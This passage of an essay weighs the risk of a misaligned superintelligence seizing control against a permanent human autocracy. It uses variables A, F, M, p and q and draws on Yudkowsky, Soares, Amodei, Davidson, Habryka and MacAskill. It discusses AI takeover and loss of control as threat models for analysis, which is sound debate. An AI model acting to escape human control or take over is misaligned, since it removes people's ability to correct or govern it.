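Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods will lose control of it. If they are right, the CCP would lose control as surely as an American company would, so beating an autocrat to superintelligence would do almost nothing to reduce the chance of a permanent autocracy. With q close to zero, hardly any extra risk of a misaligned takeover is worth accepting, whatever value one gives to A.

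In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky urged governments to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. That is close to Parfit's judgement that a war with survivors is much less bad than one without. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, published the same year, Soares wrote that he would be happy to share the future with strange minds, but that an AI would not care about other minds unless something had made it care. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give M a low value because of what they predict such an AI would do, and they could accept a future without human rulers if the AI's values were good enough.

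Amodei's claim that there is an existential imperative to keep the CCP from taking the lead implies that F is much larger than A, but it doesn't show whether A is larger than M. He could think a permanent autocracy far better than extinction and still want to stay ahead if the extra risk were small enough. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about p and q, because he thinks developers have a reasonable chance of keeping control of what they build.

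Other writers do compare the two outcomes. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, which puts A below M, at least for a ruler who used AI to seize power. If A is below M, p can be larger than q. Habryka puts Putin's idealised values far above those of a present-day AI left to itself. That would bring the limit well below q, but only if the AI served Putin's idealised values instead of his actual ones. One of Habryka's readers thought a future under Putin would be worse than extinction, which puts A below 0, as Eleanor Roosevelt's remark did for communism.

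The optimist in the debate about secure power gave a range of odds that, with the values used in that debate, puts A between about 69 and −28. If a takeover is worth 0, the largest acceptable p is then between 0.31q and 1.28q, so his range could support either a cautious policy or a reckless one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that an average surviving future would have 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have, which suggests that most free futures would also fall far short of the best one. If the best possible future is worth 100, a typical free future 10, a comfortable autocracy 5 and a takeover 0, the limit is 0.5q.
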